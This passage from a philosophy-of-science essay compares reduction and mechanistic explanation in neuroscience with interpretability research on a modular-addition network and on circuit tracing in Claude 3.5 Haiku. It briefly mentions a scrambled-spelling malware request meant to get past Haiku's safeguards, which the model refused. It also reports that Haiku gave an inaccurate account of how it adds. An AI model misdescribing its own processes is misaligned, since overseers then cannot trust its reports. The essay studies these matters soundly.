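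This is not a reduction in Nagel's sense, but Bickle also makes the factual claim that neuroscientists no longer need the intermediate levels to explain behaviour once they have found the molecule. The CREB experiment gives this claim little support. It shows that CREB makes a difference, but not how switching on genes in a nerve cell leads a mouse to sniff a stranger for longer. In the mechanists' terms, the explanation lacks productive continuity. Bickle's own formula mentions circuits, and describing what those circuits do means returning to the intermediate levels. The 1996 deletion of the NMDA receptor gene also followed Bickle's strategy, and later work on behaviour cast doubt on the conclusion researchers drew from it.

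Sullivan makes a separate objection, that when two laboratories report on "social recognition memory" in mice, we can't assume the same molecular processes produced both results. A 2005 study from another laboratory, by Karin Richter and colleagues, used the same term as the CREB study but a different procedure. The first meeting lasted four minutes instead of two, and at the second meeting the adult saw the familiar mouse together with a new one. The adults also came from a different strain and were 9 to 16 weeks old, compared with 4 to 8 months in the CREB study. Sullivan argues that each intervention explains the data of its own laboratory. Such details can matter because, in slices of hippocampus, the strength and frequency of the signals affect which chemical pathway a cell uses to activate an enzyme that can act on CREB.

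She makes the same objection to Craver, arguing that fields cannot constrain a description of one mechanism if their experiments concern different phenomena under a single name. The early history of LTP supports her objection. As late as 1975, Robert Douglas and Graham Goddard called what Bliss and Lømo had found by the name of a short-lived effect. They also waited 24 hours before repeating their stimulation, while Bliss and Lømo had often waited only 30 minutes.

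However, different procedures do not prove that the mechanisms differ. Researchers can test whether they do by varying the procedure. Taylor and colleagues did this using the same pool in the same room, and found that mice without the receptors could learn one water maze task but failed another. This confirms Sullivan's suspicion that one name can cover several abilities, but it also shows how researchers can tell them apart. Until they have done so, a multilevel account that combines results from many laboratories assumes, without testing it, that the results concern the same ability.

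### How much unity neuroscience needs

Craver defends a "mosaic" unity, in which neuroscientists connect their fields piece by piece, around particular mechanisms, without needing a single theory from which everything else follows. Levy (2016), in *The unity of neuroscience*, also rejects Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy but finds the mosaic "too minimal". His objection has some force, because neuroscientists could complete thousands of pieces without finding anything the pieces have in common.

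Levy proposes a "flat" unity that does not depend on levels. It consists of explanatory patterns that recur across the brain, such as small wiring arrangements, common computations and general principles of design. One proposed example is divisive normalization, in which a nerve cell's response is divided by the combined activity of a group of cells. Researchers have used it to explain results in both vision and smell.

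The two kinds of unity are compatible. To show that a pattern recurs across brain regions, researchers have to establish that each region works that way, which requires the local studies Craver describes. A recurring pattern may also contribute to different things in different places. Physiologists have found LTP at all three of the main excitatory synapses in the hippocampus and in many other parts of the brain, but they can't infer from this what LTP does when a mouse finds its way around a pool. Craver's mosaic unity does not depend on whether the brain contains enough common patterns to unify neuroscience, which is an empirical question.

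## A small network that adds: deriving behaviour from weights

Neuroscientists cannot measure every synapse in a mouse's hippocampus, but researchers who study a small neural network know all its weights and the rule for every step of its arithmetic, so they can calculate exactly what it will do. If a behavioural theory ever reduces to the weights, it should do so in a network like this.

The standard example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It is a network trained on addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network is a one-layer transformer, much smaller than the transformers behind language models. For each pair of numbers, it computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest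 score is its answer.

### Running the network on every input

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so anyone with the weights can run the network on all of them and write down the answers. This is a valid deduction whose premises are the weights, the rules of arithmetic and the statement that the highest score counts as the answer, which serves as a bridge law. The conclusion is a complete table of the network's behaviour, so both of Nagel's formal conditions hold.

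The table doesn't explain how the network adds, because a network that had simply stored all 12,769 answers would produce the same table. Nanda and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained the network on only 30 per cent of the pairs. It soon got all of these right while still failing on most of the others. At that stage, its answers to the training pairs matched those of the finished network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) say in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that checking a part of a network on every input gives "zero understanding" of how that part works.

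Nagel would probably have agreed, so the example doesn't refute him. He valued the reduction of heat to mechanics because it connected separate laws and led to new ones, and a table of answers does neither. The example does show that derivability by itself is worth little when someone already has all the premises.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by combining angles. The method is easier to follow modulo 7. Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 are placed evenly around a circle, so that each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Then 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

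The network does this with cosines and sines. Its first weights turn each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1 neighbouring numbers are one place apart on the circle, and at frequency 14 they are fourteen places apart. The middle of the network combines the two inputs according to a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

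A similar identity gives sin(w(a + b)). The last weights combine this with cos(w(a + b)) to give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the correct remainder. The network computes this score for several frequencies and adds the results.

The table gives the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7.

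| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every frequency puts 2 first, but each has different runners-up. When the scores are added, the correct answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 3.5.

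The runners-up are a much bigger problem modulo 113, because the positions on the circle are so close together. With one frequency, the two nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, only 0.0015 less than the correct answer. The network could widen this lead by multiplying all its scores by several hundred, but that would require large weights, which the training procedure penalizes. Using more frequencies widens the lead with a smaller penalty. Nanda and colleagues' network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.59, so the lead is 2.41, more than 1,500 times as large as with one frequency.

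Five of the 56 possible frequencies can be enough. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for modulus 113, four frequencies picked at random give at least an even chance that every wrong answer is at least 0.4 behind the correct one. They also found that networks with a single frequency occur, but rarely.

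### Testing the algorithm

A formula can fit a network's scores without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They measured the effect on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, which was 0.00000024 in the intact network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they blocked the ten directions in the activations that represent the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

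A sixth frequency was prominent in the first weights, but the later parts of the network made no significant use of it. A researcher who had looked only at the first weights would probably have counted it as part of the mechanism. Craver's test for components guards against this mistake, because a part that makes no difference to the behaviour fails the test.

The account still had a gap between the inputs and the scores, where 512 neurons each compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Nanda and colleagues showed that cosines of a and b went into this layer and cosines of a + b came out. They could also replace 433 of the neurons with simple formulas and barely harm the network's performance. But they did not explain how adding up such crude units produces a precise identity, so this part of the account was still what Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism sketch.

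Yip and colleagues filled the gap for a closely related network, modulo 59. Each neuron responds to one main frequency, and its response peaks at its own angle, or phase. These phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over the neurons then works like the schoolroom method of finding the area under a curve by cutting it into thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. The exact area is

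∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ is the phase, the integral covers one full turn, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs, apart from a constant. With the network's actual neurons, the sum differs from the exact area by only 3 to 5 per cent.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the same cancellation as a majority vote among noisy neurons. They also explain where the frequencies come from. Before training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that started out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate. Nobody could work this out from the finished weights, because training has by then removed the other frequencies.

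Knowing the mechanism also allowed Nanda and colleagues to detect changes in the network that did not show in its behaviour. Networks like this one often "grok", meaning that they suddenly begin to get new pairs right long after they have memorized the training pairs. This network did so after about 10,000 passes through the training data. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, its error on both training pairs and new pairs hardly moved. But when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the error on the training pairs rose steadily over this period, so the network was already coming to depend on them.

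They had to know the finished mechanism before they could look for its beginnings, and they could not predict when the jump would happen. Others have made predictions from the related idea that a memorizing circuit competes with a general one and that the penalty on large weights favours the more efficient of the two. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted two new effects. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to handle new pairs loses that ability.

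### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks of other sizes and with other prime moduli, which raised the hope that every network trained to add would use it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that small changes in design lead to a different algorithm. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. In one, training could adjust the attention, which determines how much the network takes from each input, while in the other the attention was fixed and equal across inputs.

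The first kind behaved like Nanda's network, and Zhong and colleagues called its algorithm the clock. The second seemed to take the average of the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, in one of the slices into which the possible answers divide it, hence the name pizza. Its direction depends on a + b, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The two algorithms therefore give different scores:

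clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equal 2. At frequency 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both sums. The pizza gives it 1 for the first sum but only 0.22 for the second, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their average is close to the centre. At frequency 2 the two numbers are much closer together, and the pizza's score for the second sum rises to 0.90.

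When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while the first network with three was right every time. For a single circle of the second network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

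Later work has made the division less clear. Yip and colleagues noticed that the clock formula explains 98 per cent of the variation in the complete scores of a supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explains 86 per cent. Most neurons also have a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, which helps with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza method is weak.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two of Zhong's own, a clock and a pizza. In the first layer of neurons, the points formed the same flat disc in both, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of Zhong's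 measures to networks trained modulo 31 under several learning rules and classified them all as clocks. The measure runs from 0 to 1, with pizzas below 0.6, and every network scored at least 0.976.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at what enters the first layer of neurons, while Zhong's measure is based on the final scores. A network could start with an average, as the pizza algorithm does, and then correct it so well that the scores hardly depend on the distance between a and b. Yip's second frequencies are a correction of this kind. The networks also differed in design, so this may not be the whole explanation.

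McCracken and colleagues propose that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all the groups. The groups have no sharp boundaries when the modulus is prime, so the match is approximate.

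Whether the networks use one algorithm or two then depends partly on how finely we describe them, as with dominance in genetics. The networks are alike at McCracken's level of description but can differ at the level of the formulas, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to predict which sums will fail when part of the network is damaged. A coarse description, however, covers more cases. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron with nearly the predicted wave pattern in a network trained on a different arithmetic task.

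### Short proofs need a mechanism

Checking every input is one way to prove something about a network. Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs for their networks, which pick the largest of four numbers, and these proofs depended on knowing the mechanism.

These networks also have an attention step, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight for each increase of one. The largest number therefore tends to dominate, and the network copies it to the output. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues first used the general layout of the network to show that it was enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. They then used the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little weight, which lets a proof treat those numbers together and assume the worst about them.

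In an experiment, Nanda and colleagues deleted the parts of a network that they couldn't explain, and the network improved. But a proof cannot assume that these parts are harmless, because it has to hold even if every small error makes the result worse. Such errors multiply as they pass from one set of weights to the next. One of the short proofs guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent accuracy for networks that are almost always right. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel out in practice.

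The method can still show how complete an explanation is. Yip and colleagues used their rectangles to prove, without running every input, that the error of the sum could not exceed 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. The gap between the bound and the actual error is a fair measure of what they had not understood, mainly how too many neurons in one region make up for too few in the next.

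Deriving behaviour from weights can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into a third. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in incompatible ways. Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into an idealized network, then calculated its lead for the correct answer over the alternatives and how much the real network could differ from it. If the difference is too small to erase that lead, the real network must be right. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to check every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations. This is evidence that those explanations are incomplete,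 though a cleverer proof might have produced a better guarantee from them.

All these networks are tiny, and people had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could generate a proof automatically from features, the patterns of activations that researchers extract from larger networks. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for single layers but not for the whole model.

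### Derivation and mechanism together

In this case, derivation and mechanistic explanation support each other, although the new mechanists usually present them as rivals. The short derivations depend on knowing the mechanism, and they mostly fail where that knowledge is incomplete. The long derivation can be done without knowing the mechanism, but it explains nothing. Povich and Craver's view that derivation is a good test of a mechanism fits these results better than Schaffner's remark that derivation is peripheral.

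The adding network also gives reductionists some support. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) starts from a description of the mechanism instead of a particular set of weights. If each neuron's input weights follow two cosine waves with random phases, and its output weights follow a wave whose phase is the sum of those two phases, then for every odd prime P the network answers (a + b) modulo P with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. Like the derivation of the allosteric curve, this derivation gets a general law of behaviour from assumptions about the parts, and by Nagel's standard it is a much better reduction than the table of 12,769 answers.

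But the key premises describe which waves the weights follow and how the phases of a neuron's inputs and outputs are related. Researchers found this arrangement by looking inside trained networks and intervening on them. The rules of arithmetic are the same for a network that memorizes and one that adds, just as the law of reversible binding is the same for normal and mutant bacteria.

A short proof also differs from an explanation. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs led to no really new insights about their networks. A researcher could understand a mechanism well and still prove little, because a proof must account for noise that is rightly left out of an explanation.

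### When several explanations pass

Researchers usually describe a mechanism in a network as a circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) connects this practice with Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, and defines circuits as the minimal parts of a network responsible for a given task. The definition is natural, but a network may have more than one such part for the same task.

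Suppose that a network adds modulo 7 using all three frequencies, each with its own neurons. Each frequency alone, or any combination of them, gives the correct answer the highest score for every pair of inputs. Seven circuits therefore give the same answers as the whole network, and the three single-frequency circuits tie for the smallest. If a circuit must also reproduce the network's scores, only the full set of three frequencies passes.

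Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that this can happen in trained networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to search systematically through the possible explanations. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm could pass the causal tests.

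Those tests rest on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match the algorithm's variables with patterns of activations so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing its pattern. For example, while a network is adding 3 and 6 modulo 7, a researcher can replace the pattern for the angle of 3 with the pattern for the angle of 5, taken from another run. If the pattern does stand for the angle, the answer should change from 2 to 4.

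In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as one likes. This is because a sufficiently complicated matching can itself identify the network's input from its activations, calculate what the algorithm would do with that input, and set the activations to produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues obtained a perfect match even with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

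The usual remedy is to allow only simple matchings, typically linear ones, which add up activations with fixed weights. Sutter and colleagues object that this assumes something about how networks store information, and that without the assumption there is no principled way to decide how complicated a matching may be. This difficulty is serious for language models but less so for the adding network, because its last step is itself linear. Nanda and colleagues found the cosines of a + b along directions given by the network's own output weights, so they did not have to choose a matching to suit their theory.

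Another possible answer, based on compact proofs, is to count the computation the matching requires. If a matching does the addition itself, anyone checking the explanation has to do that addition too, and the proof is no shorter than one that runs the network on every input. This would rule out Sutter's extreme cases, but it would not always single out one explanation, since two explanations can lead to proofs of similar length and strength.

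One can also give up the demand for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider this option, on which an explanation may be good enough if it makes correct predictions and lets people control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are less permissive and want reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Among the most important, they list simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to adjust to fit unfavourable data. They think compact proofs are promising because these proofs take many such virtues into account, but they admit that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

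The ambiguity matters more when the explanations contradict each other. The seven circuits modulo 7 are compatible, since each accurately describes something in the network that is sufficient for the right answer. The two earlier accounts of the rearranging networks did conflict, and Wu and colleagues had to look for structure that neither account described. Biologists also had to choose between explanations of the super-repressed bacteria, and they needed measurements of the repressor itself to do so. Researchers can already measure everything in a small network, so if two explanations still fit, more data of the same kind will not help. They have to decide what a good explanation should allow them to do.

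## Circuits in a large language model: mechanism sketches with gaps

Researchers could run the small adding networks on every possible input, but a language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its inputs. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on tracing how such a model reaches a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The second paper compares its problem to the one biologists face, because evolution and training are both fairly simple procedures that produce intricate mechanisms.

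### From neurons to a graph

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers contain attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which process the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

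Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a set of features to take the place of the neurons. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones. The training minimized the sum of two quantities:

error in reproducing the neurons' output + penalty for active features

Because of the penalty, most features are zero most of the time. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 of them active per token on average. The researchers labelled features by hand, mainly by looking at the texts that activated them. They call the model that uses features in place of neurons a replacement model.

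They then calculated how the features affect one another while the model processes a single prompt:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Here s and t are two features, and the weight between them follows from the weights of Haiku and of the replacement. The influences on t add up, and t becomes active if the total passes its threshold. The sum is this simple only because the researchers hold attention fixed at the pattern it had when Haiku processed the prompt. They also include "error nodes", which add the difference between the features' output and that of the real neurons. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly Haiku's output for that prompt.

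The result is a graph with features as points and influences as arrows. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they test it on Haiku itself. They push a group of features below zero, or activate a different group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

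### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate a group of "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate another group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then promote "Austin".

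When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital" directly, Haiku continued with words that were not capitals.

Inhibition can cause unintended damage in a network, as it can in a hippocampus, so swapping features is a more convincing experiment. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento". Accidental damage is unlikely to produce the correct capital of another state. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention,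 perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

The graph also has arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use a shortcut and the two-step route at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues point out that biologists often find this arrangement, a coherent feedforward loop, in living cells. They found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. Because there is more than one route, the swap shows only that changing the Texas step is enough to change the answer, not how much of the original answer came through that step.

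### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers by at least two routes at once, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a route of intermediate precision.

| Route | Features for the numbers | Features that combine them | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | "Add something near 57" | "Something near 36 plus something near 60" | "Near 92" |
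| Last digit | "Ends in 9" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | "Ends in 5" |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer without any carrying.

When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened while the size estimate stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they inhibited the features for the final 9, it answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

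The features in the third column have to exist for a reason that one can derive. A feature's total input is the sum of what it receives from the first number, f, and from the second, g. Suppose that a single feature could detect directly that two numbers add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. However,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

because the same four terms appear on both sides. If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum. In Craver's terms this is a constraint on the mechanism, and here it comes from the mathematics of the architecture instead of an experiment. It doesn't determine what the intermediate step is, and researchers had to look inside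 the model to find a memorized table of digits.

Haiku uses the same table outside arithmetic problems. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When Haiku predicts this year in a citation, the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" are active. Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the predicted year changed to 1998.

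These routes differ from the rotations in the adding networks, though perhaps less than they appear to. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found periodic patterns in how language models represent numbers, and proposed that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues see the routes they found as essentially rough and precise versions of that algorithm. But some of the features they found, such as those for sums beginning with 9, do not fit a periodic description.

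When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features as before. They think Haiku learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, but developed its way of adding separately during training. A researcher who saw only the outputs, a correct answer and a textbook account of the method, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how Haiku adds. Careful study of Haiku's mistakes might have raised doubts, but it could hardly have identified the routes. According to Darden and Maull, questions of this kind lead one field to another.

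### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own impression, since they had no formal criterion for insight. They describe their published successes as a biased sample and say that even these cover only a small part of what happens in the model.

One problem is that the replacement model only approximates the original. For Haiku, its average error in reproducing the neurons' output was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best replacement had an error of about 11.5 per cent. Without error nodes, that replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model. Errors accumulate across layers, so a modest error in each can change the predicted token.

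Error nodes correct the output but don't explain it, because they have arrows going out and none coming in. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request with its spelling scrambled to get past Haiku's safeguards. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal.

Another gap is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. In a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in front of 1945 without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct.

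Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Researchers can compensate by grouping features by hand, but the grouping depends on their judgement. Even in addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers, they at first mislabelled some features from examples of text. For example, they thought a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was a feature for sums that end in 5.

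The interventions are a less independent test of the graph than they seem. The researchers change features over a range of layers, and within that range the effects on other features automatically agree with the graph. They also usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Haiku's final output. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later but differed considerably after several layers.

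### The parts of the sketch

The table describes the Dallas case in the vocabulary of Machamer and colleagues.

| Term | Dallas case |
|---|---|
| Set-up conditions | The prompt, Haiku's weights, the fixed attention pattern |
| Entities | Groups of features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital" |
| Activities | Promoting or inhibiting another feature or a possible next token |
| Organization | The order of the layers, the positions of the tokens, the parallel routes |
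| Termination condition | "Austin" as the most probable next token |
| Bottoming out | Features and the weights between them |
| Black boxes | Error nodes, and whatever produced the attention pattern |

The graph is a mechanism sketch because it contains black boxes. Its error nodes are black boxes whose output researchers know to several decimal places, so they can measure how much is missing even when they cannot describe what is in the boxes. Zamecnik could not have said how much was missing from his diagram of protein synthesis.

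Biologists distinguish many kinds of activity, such as binding, cutting and unwinding, but every arrow in the graph stands only for an increase or a decrease. Like an entry in the table of the genetic code, the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" records a regularity but does not explain it. Interpretability researchers could examine the neurons behind the arrow and the multiplications behind the neurons, but they would probably learn little from the multiplications, which are the same for every fact the model has learned. They stop at features because their tools produce features. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that features are basic units of computation, as cells are the building blocks of organisms, but they admit that a feature is much less well defined than a cell.

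The graph is not even a small reduction in Nagel's sense, although its arrows and output follow from weights and activations by arithmetic. Nagel required the derivation of laws, and this arithmetic yields only a single output for a single prompt. The derivation is also exact only because the error nodes supply whatever the features fail to produce, and a derivation that depends on unexplained corrections is not a reduction.

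Ameisen and colleagues did look for something more like a law by studying the weights between features, which stay the same for every prompt. Most of these weights were hard to interpret. Many of the largest connect features that are never active together, so they don't affect what the model does. When the researchers kept only the features active on two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense, and the researchers recovered a general version of the routes for 36 + 59. They could therefore generalize within a narrow domain whose structure they already understood.

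### Philosophers on interpretability as mechanism discovery

Several philosophers regard this kind of research as a search for mechanisms, but they expect different things from it. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook expect the most in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They object that much research on explaining AI divides a system into separate problems and never shows how the trained system works as a whole. They argue that safety requires understanding the whole system, and that researchers should seek this understanding by coordinating several strategies of discovery, as life scientists do. By this standard, a collection of graphs for single prompts can contribute to an explanation of the model but does not provide one.

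Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) is closer to Bechtel and Richardson. Researchers decompose a network, localize functions in its components and then put the components back together to see how they produce the behaviour. The components may be neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activations. The Dallas case includes the first two steps. The swap tests part of the third, since it shows that when one component is replaced, the rest still work with the new one. But nobody has rebuilt Haiku's answer from labelled features alone, without error nodes.

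Williams and colleagues agree that the field looks for causal mechanisms, but they consider its central concepts unsettled and want philosophers to help clarify them throughout the research. They deny that lower levels are more real, so a graph that stops at features does not trouble them. They would be more concerned about what makes a pattern of activations represent Texas. Researchers label a feature based on the texts that activate it, and one of the "Texas" features responds mainly to texts about law and government in that state.

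Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set the strictest conditions for an explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). It must concern the model's internals, trace a causal process step by step, and make claims that could turn out false. It must also describe something that is really in the network, whether or not the description helps anyone. The Dallas case does well on falsifiability, because Haiku might have answered the swap with "Austin" or with nonsense. It does less well on describing what is really in the network, because the features belong to a second network that researchers trained to imitate the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that the field can succeed only if people are able to understand the explanations networks contain.

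Because of these differences, Kästner and Crook's programme fails if researchers never get beyond sketches of selected behaviours, but Rabiza's can still succeed for those behaviours.

### Parts of the model or products of the method

The replacement model may have a different structure from the original even when their outputs match. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of features on a prompt that matches Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with Denmark. With a separate set of features for each layer, they found a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. With features that can contribute to many layers, the chain collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if Haiku does strengthen the concept step by step, the graph omits those steps.

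A more general worry is that methods of this kind find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard statistical analysis seemed to show brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including learned features and some causal analyses, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

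This objection is strong against the labels but weaker against the swap. A network with random weights has no tendency to answer "Austin", so it has no behaviour for a Texas step to explain, and a plausible label could not make it answer "Sacramento". But the proposal would improve the Dallas experiment too. A definite alternative is that any strong enough push toward California makes Haiku mention California's capital, whether or not a Texas step produced the original answer. This is a serious possibility because there is a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

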